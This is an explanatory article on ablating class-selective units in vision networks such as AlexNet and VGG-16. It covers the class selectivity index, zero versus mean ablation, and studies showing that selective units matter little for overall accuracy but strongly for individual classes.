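# Ablating class-selective units in vision networks, and what it implies for removing capabilities

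## What is a class-selective unit, and what does ablating one show?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bed", "dog" or "ski resort". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Some components of a trained classifier respond strongly to pictures of one class and weakly or not at all to the rest. Researchers call these components class-selective units. Since 2018, several groups have switched such units off, a procedure called ablation, to test whether the network depends on them. The results bear on whether someone can remove one ability from a network by finding and deleting the parts that respond to it.

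### Inside an image classifier

Much of the early work examined AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes AlexNet's layout. The first of its five convolutional layers holds 96 filters, each an 11-by-11 patch of weights that slides across the image four pixels at a time. At every position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Arranged by position, each filter's results form a 55-by-55 grid called a feature map. The next four layers apply their own filters to the feature maps from the layer below. Two fully connected layers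 of 4,096 neurons each follow, and then 1,000 output neurons, one per category.

In a fully connected layer every neuron takes input from everything in the layer before. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, give the formula for a neuron's output. In lighter notation, the output $y_j$ of neuron $j$ is

$$y_j = \sigma(w_{1,j}\,t_1 + w_{2,j}\,t_2 + \dots + w_{n,j}\,t_n + b_j)$$

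Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the outputs of the $n$ neurons in the previous layer, $w_{p,j}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $p$ to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is an activation function. $\sigma$ is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of a ReLU neuron is therefore never negative, and it is often exactly zero.

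A "unit" here is either a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map in a convolutional layer, as in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). Output neurons are class-selective by design, since each stands for one class. Hidden units are more interesting because nobody assigns them a role.

### Why selective units drew attention

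Neuroscientists have long studied the brain by recording from single cells and noting which stimuli make each one fire. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) traces this practice from Sherrington and Adrian in the early twentieth century to Hubel and Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats, and credits it with several Nobel Prizes. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* describes a 1972 manifesto for the approach, in which the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that a perception depends on a small number of active cells in a very large, mostly silent population.

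The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires for one's grandmother and nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a surgeon finds and removes the brain cells that encode a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is, but has lost every association with his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. The first operation is an ablation experiment with the hoped-for result, since it removes one concept and leaves related ones intact.

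Later recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes found cells that come surprisingly close. The best known responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow in a picture without Aniston, and did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. Experimenters can test a brain cell on only so many pictures, so any label they give it is provisional. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* also cautions that a cell that responded to nothing might have proved selective if the researchers had shown its preferred concept. Artificial networks are much easier to study because a researcher can run every image through the network and record every unit.

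Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, name grandmother neurons as their inspiration. They trained a network on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested each neuron as a detector. For faces, they chose a threshold, counted every image that activated the neuron above it as a face and every other image as something else, and measured how often this was right. The best neuron for faces was right 81.7% of the time. The best neuron for cats, which became known as the "cat neuron", was right about 75% of the time. Answering "no" to every image would have scored 64.8%, so the neuron did respond more strongly to cats but was a fairly poor cat detector by itself. Le and colleagues did not switch it off to see what the network lost.

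Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network with AlexNet's layout on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They showed paid annotators the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked what the images had in common. Although the training labels named only places, 15 of the 256 units at the top of the convolutional layers responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most to a different type of lamp. Another 115 matched no object. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears in the pictures (0.54). This suggests, but does not prove, that the units matter to the task.

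*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an especially clear example of a class-selective unit in a later scene classifier. The unit separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%, even though the network's training labels did not include "airplane".

### The class selectivity index

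To compare units, Morcos and colleagues needed a number for "responds mainly to one class". They adapted one from systems neuroscience, where experimenters use similar indices to describe, for example, how strongly a cell in a monkey's visual cortex prefers one direction of motion. The calculation goes like this:

1. Run the test images through the network and record the unit's output for each. For a feature map, average all its entries to get one number per image.
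2. Average these numbers within each class, which gives one mean per class.
3. Call the highest class mean $\mu_{max}$, and the mean over all the other classes $\mu_{-max}$.
4. Compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

With ReLU outputs, the index ranges from 0, for a unit whose mean activation is the same for every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one class. A dead unit outputs zero for every image, which would make the denominator zero, so Leavitt and Morcos add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator to give dead units a score of 0.

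If there are ten classes, a unit with a mean activation of 3.0 for dogs and 0.5 for each of the other classes has a selectivity index of (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.0 + 0.5), or 0.71.

Suppose instead that a unit has a mean of 2.0 for five of the classes and zero for the other five. Its highest mean is 2.0, and the average over the remaining nine classes, four at 2.0 and five at zero, is 0.89, so the index is about 0.38. Yet this unit splits the ten classes in half, which could be very useful to a classifier. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class.

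A third unit barely fires. Its mean activation is 0.001 for trucks and zero for everything else, yet its index is 1, the maximum. The size of the response cancels out of the ratio, so a unit that responds strongly, but only to trucks, would also have an index of 1.

High scores also become easier to get as the number of classes grows. By the same arithmetic, a unit equally active for 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and inactive for the other 950 scores 0.91, even though it doesn't favor any single class. This may partly explain why Gale and colleagues found scores above 0.9 in 1,487 of the 2,239 units they sampled from AlexNet's second fully connected layer.

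Averages also hide the spread within a class, so a high selectivity index does not make a unit a reliable detector of its preferred class. Gale and colleagues examined an AlexNet unit that scored 0.92, with Monarch butterflies as its preferred class. Its activation was exactly zero for about 5.8% of the Monarch pictures. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, over 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs. That figure is so high partly because only 1,241 of the roughly 720,000 images showed Monarchs, so even a small share of the other images outnumbers them.

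### How ablation works

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes ablation as the neural-network counterpart of lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage a region of the brain and look for the behaviour that suffers, but far more precise. The researcher first measures the intact network's accuracy on a set of test images, then runs the same images again while replacing the chosen unit's output with a constant (for a feature map, every entry in the grid). The later layers process the altered input as usual. The drop in accuracy measures the unit's importance. The weights don't change and the network isn't retrained, so the ablation is completely reversible.

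In the neuron formula, unit $p$ contributes $w_{p,j}\,t_p$ to the sum inside each neuron $j$ of the next layer. Setting $t_p$ to zero deletes that term. Setting it to some other constant makes the term the same for every image, which amounts to a small change in the bias. Either way, the unit no longer passes any information about the image to later layers.

Trained networks usually have more units than they need, and several may carry the same information, so removing a single unit often changes very little. Amjad and colleagues therefore prefer cumulative ablation, which means removing more and more units in a stated order and recording accuracy at each step. The order might be random or run from most to least selective.

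The main alternative to setting a unit's output to zero is setting it to the unit's mean output over the training images. Morcos and colleagues compared the two on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Cumulative ablation to the mean did significantly more damage than ablation to zero, although one might expect it to do less because the mean lies in the middle of what the unit normally produces. They therefore used zero for all their experiments. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, though in a few cases their fully connected networks were slightly more robust to ablation to the mean.

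ReLU probably explains why ablating to zero had such a mild effect. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a unit that averages 3.0 on dogs and outputs zero on everything else has a mean of 0.3. Ablating it to zero doesn't change its output on the nine tenths of images that aren't dogs, whereas ablating it to 0.3 adds a faint dog signal to all of them. These signals add up when many units are ablated at once. Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit had a similarly lopsided distribution, with an output of zero on 596,734 images.

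In networks whose units do not rest at zero, setting a unit to zero may not be neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) derives that zero is neutral only if it falls midway between the unit's normal values on the two kinds of input being compared. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a newer family of image networks, which carry a few extra slots called registers alongside the pieces of the image. Zeroing the registers disrupted the network's internal attention patterns more with each layer, while replacing them with their means preserved the patterns. However, using the mean removes only what varies across the chosen images and keeps whatever is constant across them, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. Trying both methods is therefore a sensible precaution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell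 Us?* (2026) relied on zero in its experiments but included a rerun with means.

### What a unit responds to, and what the network uses it for

A unit can be selective without being important to the network. Its selectivity depends on the weights leading into it, while its importance depends on the weights leading out and on what the other units are doing. For example, a unit could respond only to snow, but if every weight leading out of it is close to zero, the network makes almost no use of it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that people are tempted to assume a unit with an easily named preference is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) report their own finding that "cat neurons" were easier to interpret than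 confusing neurons but no more important.

A unit can be important for overall accuracy, which averages over all classes, or for accuracy on a single class. Researchers measure single-class accuracy in two ways. Some report the share of that class's images that the network recognises. Bau and colleagues instead use a balanced two-way test, in which the network has to tell one class from all the others and guessing gives 50%. The scales are not interchangeable. Bau and colleagues' intact scene classifier scored 81.4% on the two-way test for ski resorts and 53.3% overall, where guessing among 365 classes would give 0.27%. A network that never answers "ski resort" recognises 0% of ski resorts, but still gets 50% on the two-way test.

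The choice between measuring overall and single-class accuracy matters most for the most selective units. If a ReLU unit has a selectivity index of exactly 1, it outputs zero on every test image outside its preferred class, so ablating it to zero cannot change how the network classifies those images. Ablation can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points with ten equally common classes, and by at most a tenth of a point with 1,000, even if the network then misclassifies every image in the preferred class.

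Deleting a unit that responds to one class might stop the network from recognizing that class, if the later layers rely on that unit and no other unit carries the same information. The scene classifier with 15 building units gives reason to doubt this, since 14 would remain after one was deleted. Even if the network still recognized the class, the result would not show whether it had needed to learn selective units, because, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, ablation removes a unit from a network that trained with the unit in place. Researchers are still running the experiment on new kinds of network. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, zeroing the neurons specific to certain classes, including classical music and jazz, affected those classes more than zeroing randomly chosen neurons did.

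## Are the most selective units the ones whose loss hurts a network most?

The most selective units are not the ones whose loss most hurts a network's overall performance. Morcos and colleagues compared the selectivity of units with the damage from ablating them. In one network they found almost no link, and in another the more selective units tended to matter less. Selectivity takes up only the last part of their paper. Most of it is about why some networks classify new images well while others only memorise their training images, and those results gave them reason to doubt that selective units matter much.

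### The three networks

Morcos and colleagues worked with networks of very different sizes:

- a small fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits
- an 11-layer convolutional network, with 64 to 512 feature maps per layer, trained on CIFAR-10
- a 50-layer residual network, or ResNet (a design in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers), trained on ImageNet

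For ImageNet they used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

The "single directions" in the paper's title are a slightly broader idea than units. The outputs of a layer with 512 units define a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per unit, and ablating a unit removes its axis. A direction can be one of these axes, or it can run at an angle to them and correspond to a weighted mix of units.

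### Networks that memorise break sooner

The first experiments used training sets in which some fraction of the labels had been reassigned at random, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". The new labels have no relation to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by memorizing each one. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that deep networks can do this.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated more and more units in random order, and repeated this with ten different orders so that the result would not depend on any one of them. They drew units from every layer of the MNIST network and from the last three layers of each of the two convolutional networks. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network cannot generalise from random labels. Every curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance, but the curves differ in how quickly they fall. Networks trained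 on shuffled labels were significantly more sensitive to ablation than networks trained on true labels, although the curves were not always ordered exactly by the fraction of labels shuffled.

The paper offers a rough intuition based on description length, the length of the shortest complete account of what a network has learned. For true labels the account can be short, since a rule like "two closed loops, one above the other, make an 8" covers thousands of pictures. For shuffled labels it has to list each picture with its label. The memorising network therefore uses more of its capacity, and so more directions, to store what it has learned, and removing a random direction is more likely to remove something it relies on. The argument assumes that memorising takes up a non-negligible share of the network's capacity. In a vast network with a handful of memorised pictures, a random ablation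 would probably miss them.

A network might also store information in mixtures of units, and ablating one unit at a time is a poor test of that. Another experiment therefore added random noise to every unit at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and gradually increased it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets used for this test, the networks trained on shuffled labels again failed sooner.

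Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks differ in the same way. They trained 200 networks of identical layout on the unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). They chose different learning rates to get a spread of good and bad results. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, the relation between performance on new images and resistance to ablation looked more like a jump between two regimes than a smooth trend. They suspect that the training procedure may have settled on only a few kinds of solution, but they also saw the relation within individual clusters of networks.

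To compare many networks, the researchers reduced each ablation curve to one number, the area under it, with the fraction of units removed running from 0 to 1. If a ten-class network stays at 100% accuracy until half its units are removed, then drops straight to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, the area is 0.55. If it drops after losing a tenth of its units, the area is 0.19.

The paper also reports results for 192 more CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (how many images the network processes between adjustments). The area under the curve had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. So someone could use the area to rank these networks fairly well without any test images. In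 repeated random draws of 48 settings, the one with the largest area was among the ten most accurate 98% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random pick. It was the most accurate only 13% of the time, but on average it was just one percentage point less accurate than the best.

In an MNIST network, the area also began to fall during training when performance on the training images and on new images started to diverge, the usual sign that a network has begun to memorise. The authors suggest that people could use this drop to decide when to stop training, but say the method first needs testing on more complicated datasets.

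All of this is correlational, and dropout, the obvious way to make a network depend less on single units, did not fully work. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity can still memorise under dropout by storing the same information in several units, with only enough copies to survive the fraction dropped in training. Their MNIST experiments fit this account. They trained networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, on either true or fully shuffled labels. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the fraction of units ablated exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Past that point, the shuffled-label networks deteriorated much faster, while the true-label networks held up about equally well whatever the dropout fraction.

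### Selectivity against damage

These results raised doubts about the attention researchers had given to selective units. If the networks that generalise best depend least on any single unit, a unit that responds to cats may contribute little to recognising them. The earlier experiments could not test this because they ablated units in random order, which mixed selective and unselective units together.

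To test this directly, Morcos and colleagues took networks trained on true labels, computed each unit's class selectivity index, and ablated the units one at a time. They measured damage as the rise in test loss. Loss goes up when the network assigns less probability to the right answer, even if the network's answer stays the same, so it captures small changes that accuracy misses.

In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage from ablating it (Spearman correlation 0.095), and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

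The correlation of −0.428 pools feature maps from every layer. Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, and in all three networks ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Those two trends alone would produce a negative correlation in the pooled data, even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. Separate correlations for each layer showed that the vast majority of the negative relation came from the early layers, and that the later layers had no relation.

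Early layers mostly respond to edges and simple textures, so their units are not what people mean by cat neurons. The units that do resemble cat neurons are mostly in later layers, where selective units were neither more nor less important than others. However, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, later found a negative relation close to the output in AlexNet and a deeper network, VGG-19.

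Measuring damage over all classes also makes the most selective units look less important, since ablating a unit that is active for only one class cannot affect the others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that the average damage is small but found that accuracy on some classes drops sharply.

### Checking the selectivity index

The result might have been due to the selectivity index, which gives a low score to a unit that carries information about many classes. A repeat of the experiments therefore used mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class of the picture. The two measures can rank units in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for every image of one class and off for all other images provides about 0.47 bits of information. A unit that is on for five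 classes and off for the other five has a much lower selectivity index but provides a full bit.

Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage, though the results were a little less consistent than those for selectivity, with some sign of a relation in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Because both measures predicted damage poorly, it is less likely that a strong relation was missed just because selectivity was an unsuitable index.

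Another check used the L1 norm of a filter, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Engineers who shrink networks by deleting filters had already found that this sum predicts fairly well how much a deletion will hurt the network. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage, the two measures should correlate. They did not correlate in the ImageNet network, and they correlated negatively in the CIFAR-10 network. This result agrees with the ablations but is weaker evidence, because two measures can each correlate at 0.7 with the same outcome and still be uncorrelated with each other.

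### Are selective units harmful?

In their discussion, Morcos and colleagues go further and suggest that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful* to network performance". They also suggest that methods for understanding networks through such units may mislead, including activation maximisation, which searches for the artificial image that most strongly activates a unit.

The evidence that selectivity harms a network is weak. It consists of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network and the observation that batch normalisation, a training technique that usually improves networks, lowers the selectivity of their units. But the negative correlation shows only that removing more selective units tends to reduce performance less. Showing harm would require finding that ablating selective units improves performance, or that networks trained to have fewer of them perform better. The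 paper leaves the question of whether selectivity helps or hurts to further work.

The warning about visualisation is better supported, provided it is limited to explanations of the whole network. A picture of what excites a unit can describe that unit accurately, but a gallery of the most recognisable units is misleading as an explanation of how the network classifies images, because the hard-to-interpret units left out may matter just as much. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that units critical to the computation were as likely to have ambiguous preferences as clear ones. It adds that the same seems to hold in the brain, where cells with clear preferences are relatively uncommon and cells with ambiguous ones often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse many of them together.

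Some earlier evidence pointed the other way. In 2017 David Bau and others compared many networks and found that those with more concept-selective units did better on a dataset of human actions. Morcos and colleagues reply that this study compared the absolute number of selective units across networks of different size and depth. A bigger network will have more selective units if the proportion stays the same, and a deeper one will have more because selectivity rises with depth. Either size or depth could therefore produce the correlation even if the selective units weren't responsible for the better performance. Morcos and colleagues also concede that the two studies are hard to compare because they used different data and measures of selectivity.

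### What predicts damage better

Morcos and colleagues claim only that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance. They say explicitly that their 2018 result does not imply that all units are equally dispensable, or that nobody can tell in advance which ones matter. Barrett and colleagues name the sum of a feature map's absolute weights as one of the best known signals of its importance, and suggest that the size of a unit's response may be the deciding factor.

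This would help explain why the selectivity index, which ignores the size of the response, does so badly. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) considered selectivity and activation strength together to find the groups of units whose ablation does the most damage. They were responding to linear probing, a popular method in which researchers train a simple classifier on a network's internal activations and see which units it relies on. These probes identify highly selective units as the most important. But a probe shows only what information can be read from the units, and the network's later layers may not use that information.

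Weight size is also only a proxy for importance, and researchers are still testing it. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites the 2018 result as evidence against selectivity and examines the same question for individual weights. It ranks every weight in a network by absolute value, splits the ranking into intervals, and measures how much of the accuracy each interval accounts for, partly by deleting that interval's weights and retraining.

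### Units selective for edges

The other caveat in the 2018 paper is that Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, which are very abstract features. They did not test whether the result carries over to simpler features such as colours, textures or edges, and they say this remains unclear.

That result seems not to extend to selectivity for edges, at least. Ukita, also in 2018, studied how strongly units in convolutional networks prefer edges at one angle, a property called orientation selectivity. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that ablating units with high orientation selectivity reduced accuracy more than ablating units with little selectivity. Orientation selectivity also correlated with how well networks generalised.

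Leavitt and Morcos see no contradiction here, because orientation, which describes part of the image, is much less abstract than class, which is a category with a meaning. How each property is spread over the images probably matters too. Nearly vertical edges occur in pictures of beds, dogs and ski resorts, so a network that loses its detector for them may get worse at recognizing all three, whereas losing a unit that responds only to beds would mostly affect beds.

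## What happens to individual classes when a unit is removed?

Removing a single unit from an image classifier can badly damage a few classes while overall accuracy hardly changes. Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba showed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They were replying to Morcos and colleagues, who had measured damage over all classes together. For example, they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

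### One unit, a few damaged classes

Each class had the same number of test images, so a 23-point loss in one of the 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even a drop from 100% to 0% in one class would lower it by only 0.27 points.

The test set had 73,000 photographs, 200 per class. Removing the bed unit reduced the number of correctly classified photographs by 46 for youth hostels and 30 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 146 photographs, so these two classes account for perhaps half of the drop, though the published figures are too rounded to say exactly. The rest is the net result of smaller losses and gains in other classes.

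Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet18 each on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. They then removed units one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for every class. The classes that got worse were usually related to what the unit responded to. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on white backgrounds mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Each removal also slightly improved a few classes that had no obvious connection to what the unit responded to.

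These examples are not rare. In the last convolutional layer of the Places version of AlexNet, more than half the units each lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed. Yet no removal in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

### Could the worst-hit class just be unlucky?

When a unit is removed, one of the 365 classes will always lose the most accuracy, even if the unit had nothing to do with that class. Suppose removing a unit randomly changed whether one photograph in ten was classified correctly, as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong. No class would lose accuracy on average, but with 200 photographs per class, the unluckiest class would lose six or seven points by chance alone. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too big to explain this way, but a loss of 10 points is weaker evidence of the unit's importance to a class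 than it seems.

A control experiment in the same paper helps here. Instead of removing units, the researchers removed random directions, which are mixtures of all the units in a layer. For two units with outputs $a$ and $b$, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Rotating the axes back recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, so the rotation alone does not change the network. Setting the first coordinate to zero before rotating back gives $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, so both units lose what they had in common, but neither is removed entirely.

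As a comparison, the experiment randomly rotated a whole layer and removed one rotated coordinate at a time. Chance affects which class is hit worst, and how badly, just as much here as when a real unit is removed. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, though, removing a real unit typically did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction. Information about particular classes therefore lines up better with individual units than with arbitrary mixtures of them. Real units also mattered slightly more for overall accuracy, but the gap was visible only when the plot was magnified a thousandfold.

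### Can selectivity predict which class will suffer?

Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-hit class but less overall. The paper's correlation plots show a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so the correlation with selectivity is negative for the worst-hit class and positive for overall accuracy. The overall result agrees with Morcos and colleagues. The sum of a unit's absolute weights, which doesn't distinguish between classes, predicted both kinds of damage.

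It is harder to say which class a given unit's removal will hurt most. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple statistical model to the last convolutional layer of three copies, then asked it to name the most damaged class for each unit in the other two. They tried three descriptions of a unit:

- its selectivity for each class, which gave the right answer 38.08% of the time
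- the correlation between its activity and the probability the network assigned to each class (38.28%)
- how well the places where it was active in an image overlapped with each of 1,198 visual concepts, such as beds or wheels (38.67%)

Averaging the three predictions gave 39.06%. The paper reports that overlap with concepts did better than the other two, but its lead is only two or three units out of the 512 that the two test networks have in total in this layer.

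That is far better than a blind guess, so what a unit responds to is very informative, but it still points to the wrong class about three times in five. As Leavitt and Morcos noted, the class harmed by removing a unit is not always the one the unit responds to most. Some of these errors are probably near misses. For example, someone guessing which class depends most on the bed unit would likely choose bedrooms, which would count as a mistake in this test because youth hostels lost more accuracy.

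The damage may also depend on how strongly a unit responds. Hayne and colleagues divided the units of each layer into 16 equal groups, according to how selective they were for a given class and how active they were on average. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct answer fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In AlexNet, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups. In one layer, it lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Many other groups of selective units made little difference when removed, so a ranking by selectivity alone mixes a few units whose removal is damaging with many whose removal is harmless.

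### Why other classes sometimes gain

A classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. A unit that raises the bedroom score helps the classifier recognize bedrooms, but it can also make it mislabel another room as a bedroom because the room has a sofa that looks like a bed. Removing the unit causes some bedrooms to be misclassified, but the other room may then be classified correctly.

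Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. They suspect that training had reduced accuracy on 5s slightly while getting many more of the other digits right. Removing another unit lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9, while removing a third affected almost only 1s.

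Kanda and colleagues looked for this trade-off in much larger networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. They concentrated on the two fully connected layers before the output, fc6 and fc7, deleting one unit at a time and measuring the change in loss over all categories. In fc6, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19, so the more selective units mattered less overall. In fc7, the correlation was only about −0.1 in both networks.

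Deleting some of the selective units reduced the overall loss. To find out why, Kanda and colleagues examined the 597 such units in AlexNet's fc6 that were more selective than the median. Deleting one of these units typically increased the loss on its preferred category and reduced it on the others. The same happened with 621 units in VGG-19.

Part of this result follows from how the units were chosen. If deleting a unit lowers the total loss but raises the loss for one class, it must lower the loss for the other classes taken together. The harm to the preferred class is the informative part, because it shows that units that seem useless or harmful when judged by total loss still helped with one class.

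The effects were also tiny. Deleting a typical fc6 unit changed AlexNet's loss by about 0.05%. Kanda and colleagues used only the five best-recognised images in each category, and loss can fall without any of the network's answers changing. The single-unit results therefore don't show that deleting a selective unit helps a network recognise more images.

They then deleted many units at once, leaving 1,000 in the layer, and varied the share of remaining units that came from the less selective half, this time measuring top-5 accuracy. Networks with a mixture did better than networks with only selective or only unselective units, so the negative correlation for single units was a poor guide to which units to keep. "Unselective" is relative, because the median selectivity index in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90, and Kanda and colleagues say that "relatively non-selective" might be a better name.

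### How many units does a class depend on?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed several units in succession to see how far accuracy on a single class would fall. At each step they removed whichever remaining unit would reduce that accuracy the most. They repeated the procedure for every class in the Places version of AlexNet. The average accuracy on the targeted class started at about 50%. Removing the first 5 units lowered this average by about 28 points, and removing the first 10 lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

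The layer has 256 units, so choosing 10 this way takes about 2,500 trial removals for each class. With so many trials, some units will look important by luck if the same images are used to choose the units and measure the damage. The paper doesn't mention using separate images for the two steps, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in 2020. They used VGG-16, a deeper network, also trained on the 365 kinds of place, and removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer individually. They ranked the units by how much each removal hurt a class on the training images, then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on new images. For ski resorts, they found:

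| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy (two-way test, chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way score averages the share of ski resorts the network recognises and the share of other scenes it correctly rejects. If the test uses the network's ordinary answers, the second share should be close to 100%, because the network rarely mistakes one of the other 364 kinds of place for a ski resort. A score of 81.4% then means that the intact network recognised about 63% of ski resorts. Removing 4 units lowered this to about 28%, and removing 20 lowered it to about 7%.

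Other classes behaved like ski resorts. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, the average two-way score fell to 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered the score by an average of only 3.6 points. So a small part of the layer is enough to tell one class from the rest, and the network does badly on that class without it.

Ski resorts cannot account for most of the small fall in all-class accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%. One class out of 365 can lower the average by at most 0.27 points, so at least 0.4 of the 0.7 points lost must come from other classes. This is collateral damage, meaning performance lost on classes that the network was supposed to keep. Three other classes losing about 50 points each would produce a loss of this size, but so would many classes each losing a little, and the average alone doesn't show which happened.

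### The important units detect shared features

The four most important units for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, trees and houses, and none is specific to ski resorts. A photograph of a ski resort usually contains several of these things, and the network seems to recognise the class from the combination. Other outdoor scenes also contain snow or trees, which probably explains much of the harm to other classes when these units are removed.

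Bau and colleagues found that different classes relied on different but overlapping combinations of units in this layer. Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched recognisable concepts best, while units that did so for one class or none were harder to interpret. A clear label like "snow" therefore doesn't show that a unit matters to only one class, and may even suggest that it matters to several.

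In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked units by how much removing each one damaged the class, without using the class selectivity index. Their result shows that a class depends heavily on a few units in this layer, and that someone can find those units by removing units one at a time. It does not show that looking for the units most active on ski resorts would also find them. The important units were mostly more active on the classes they supported, but so are many units that the network hardly uses.

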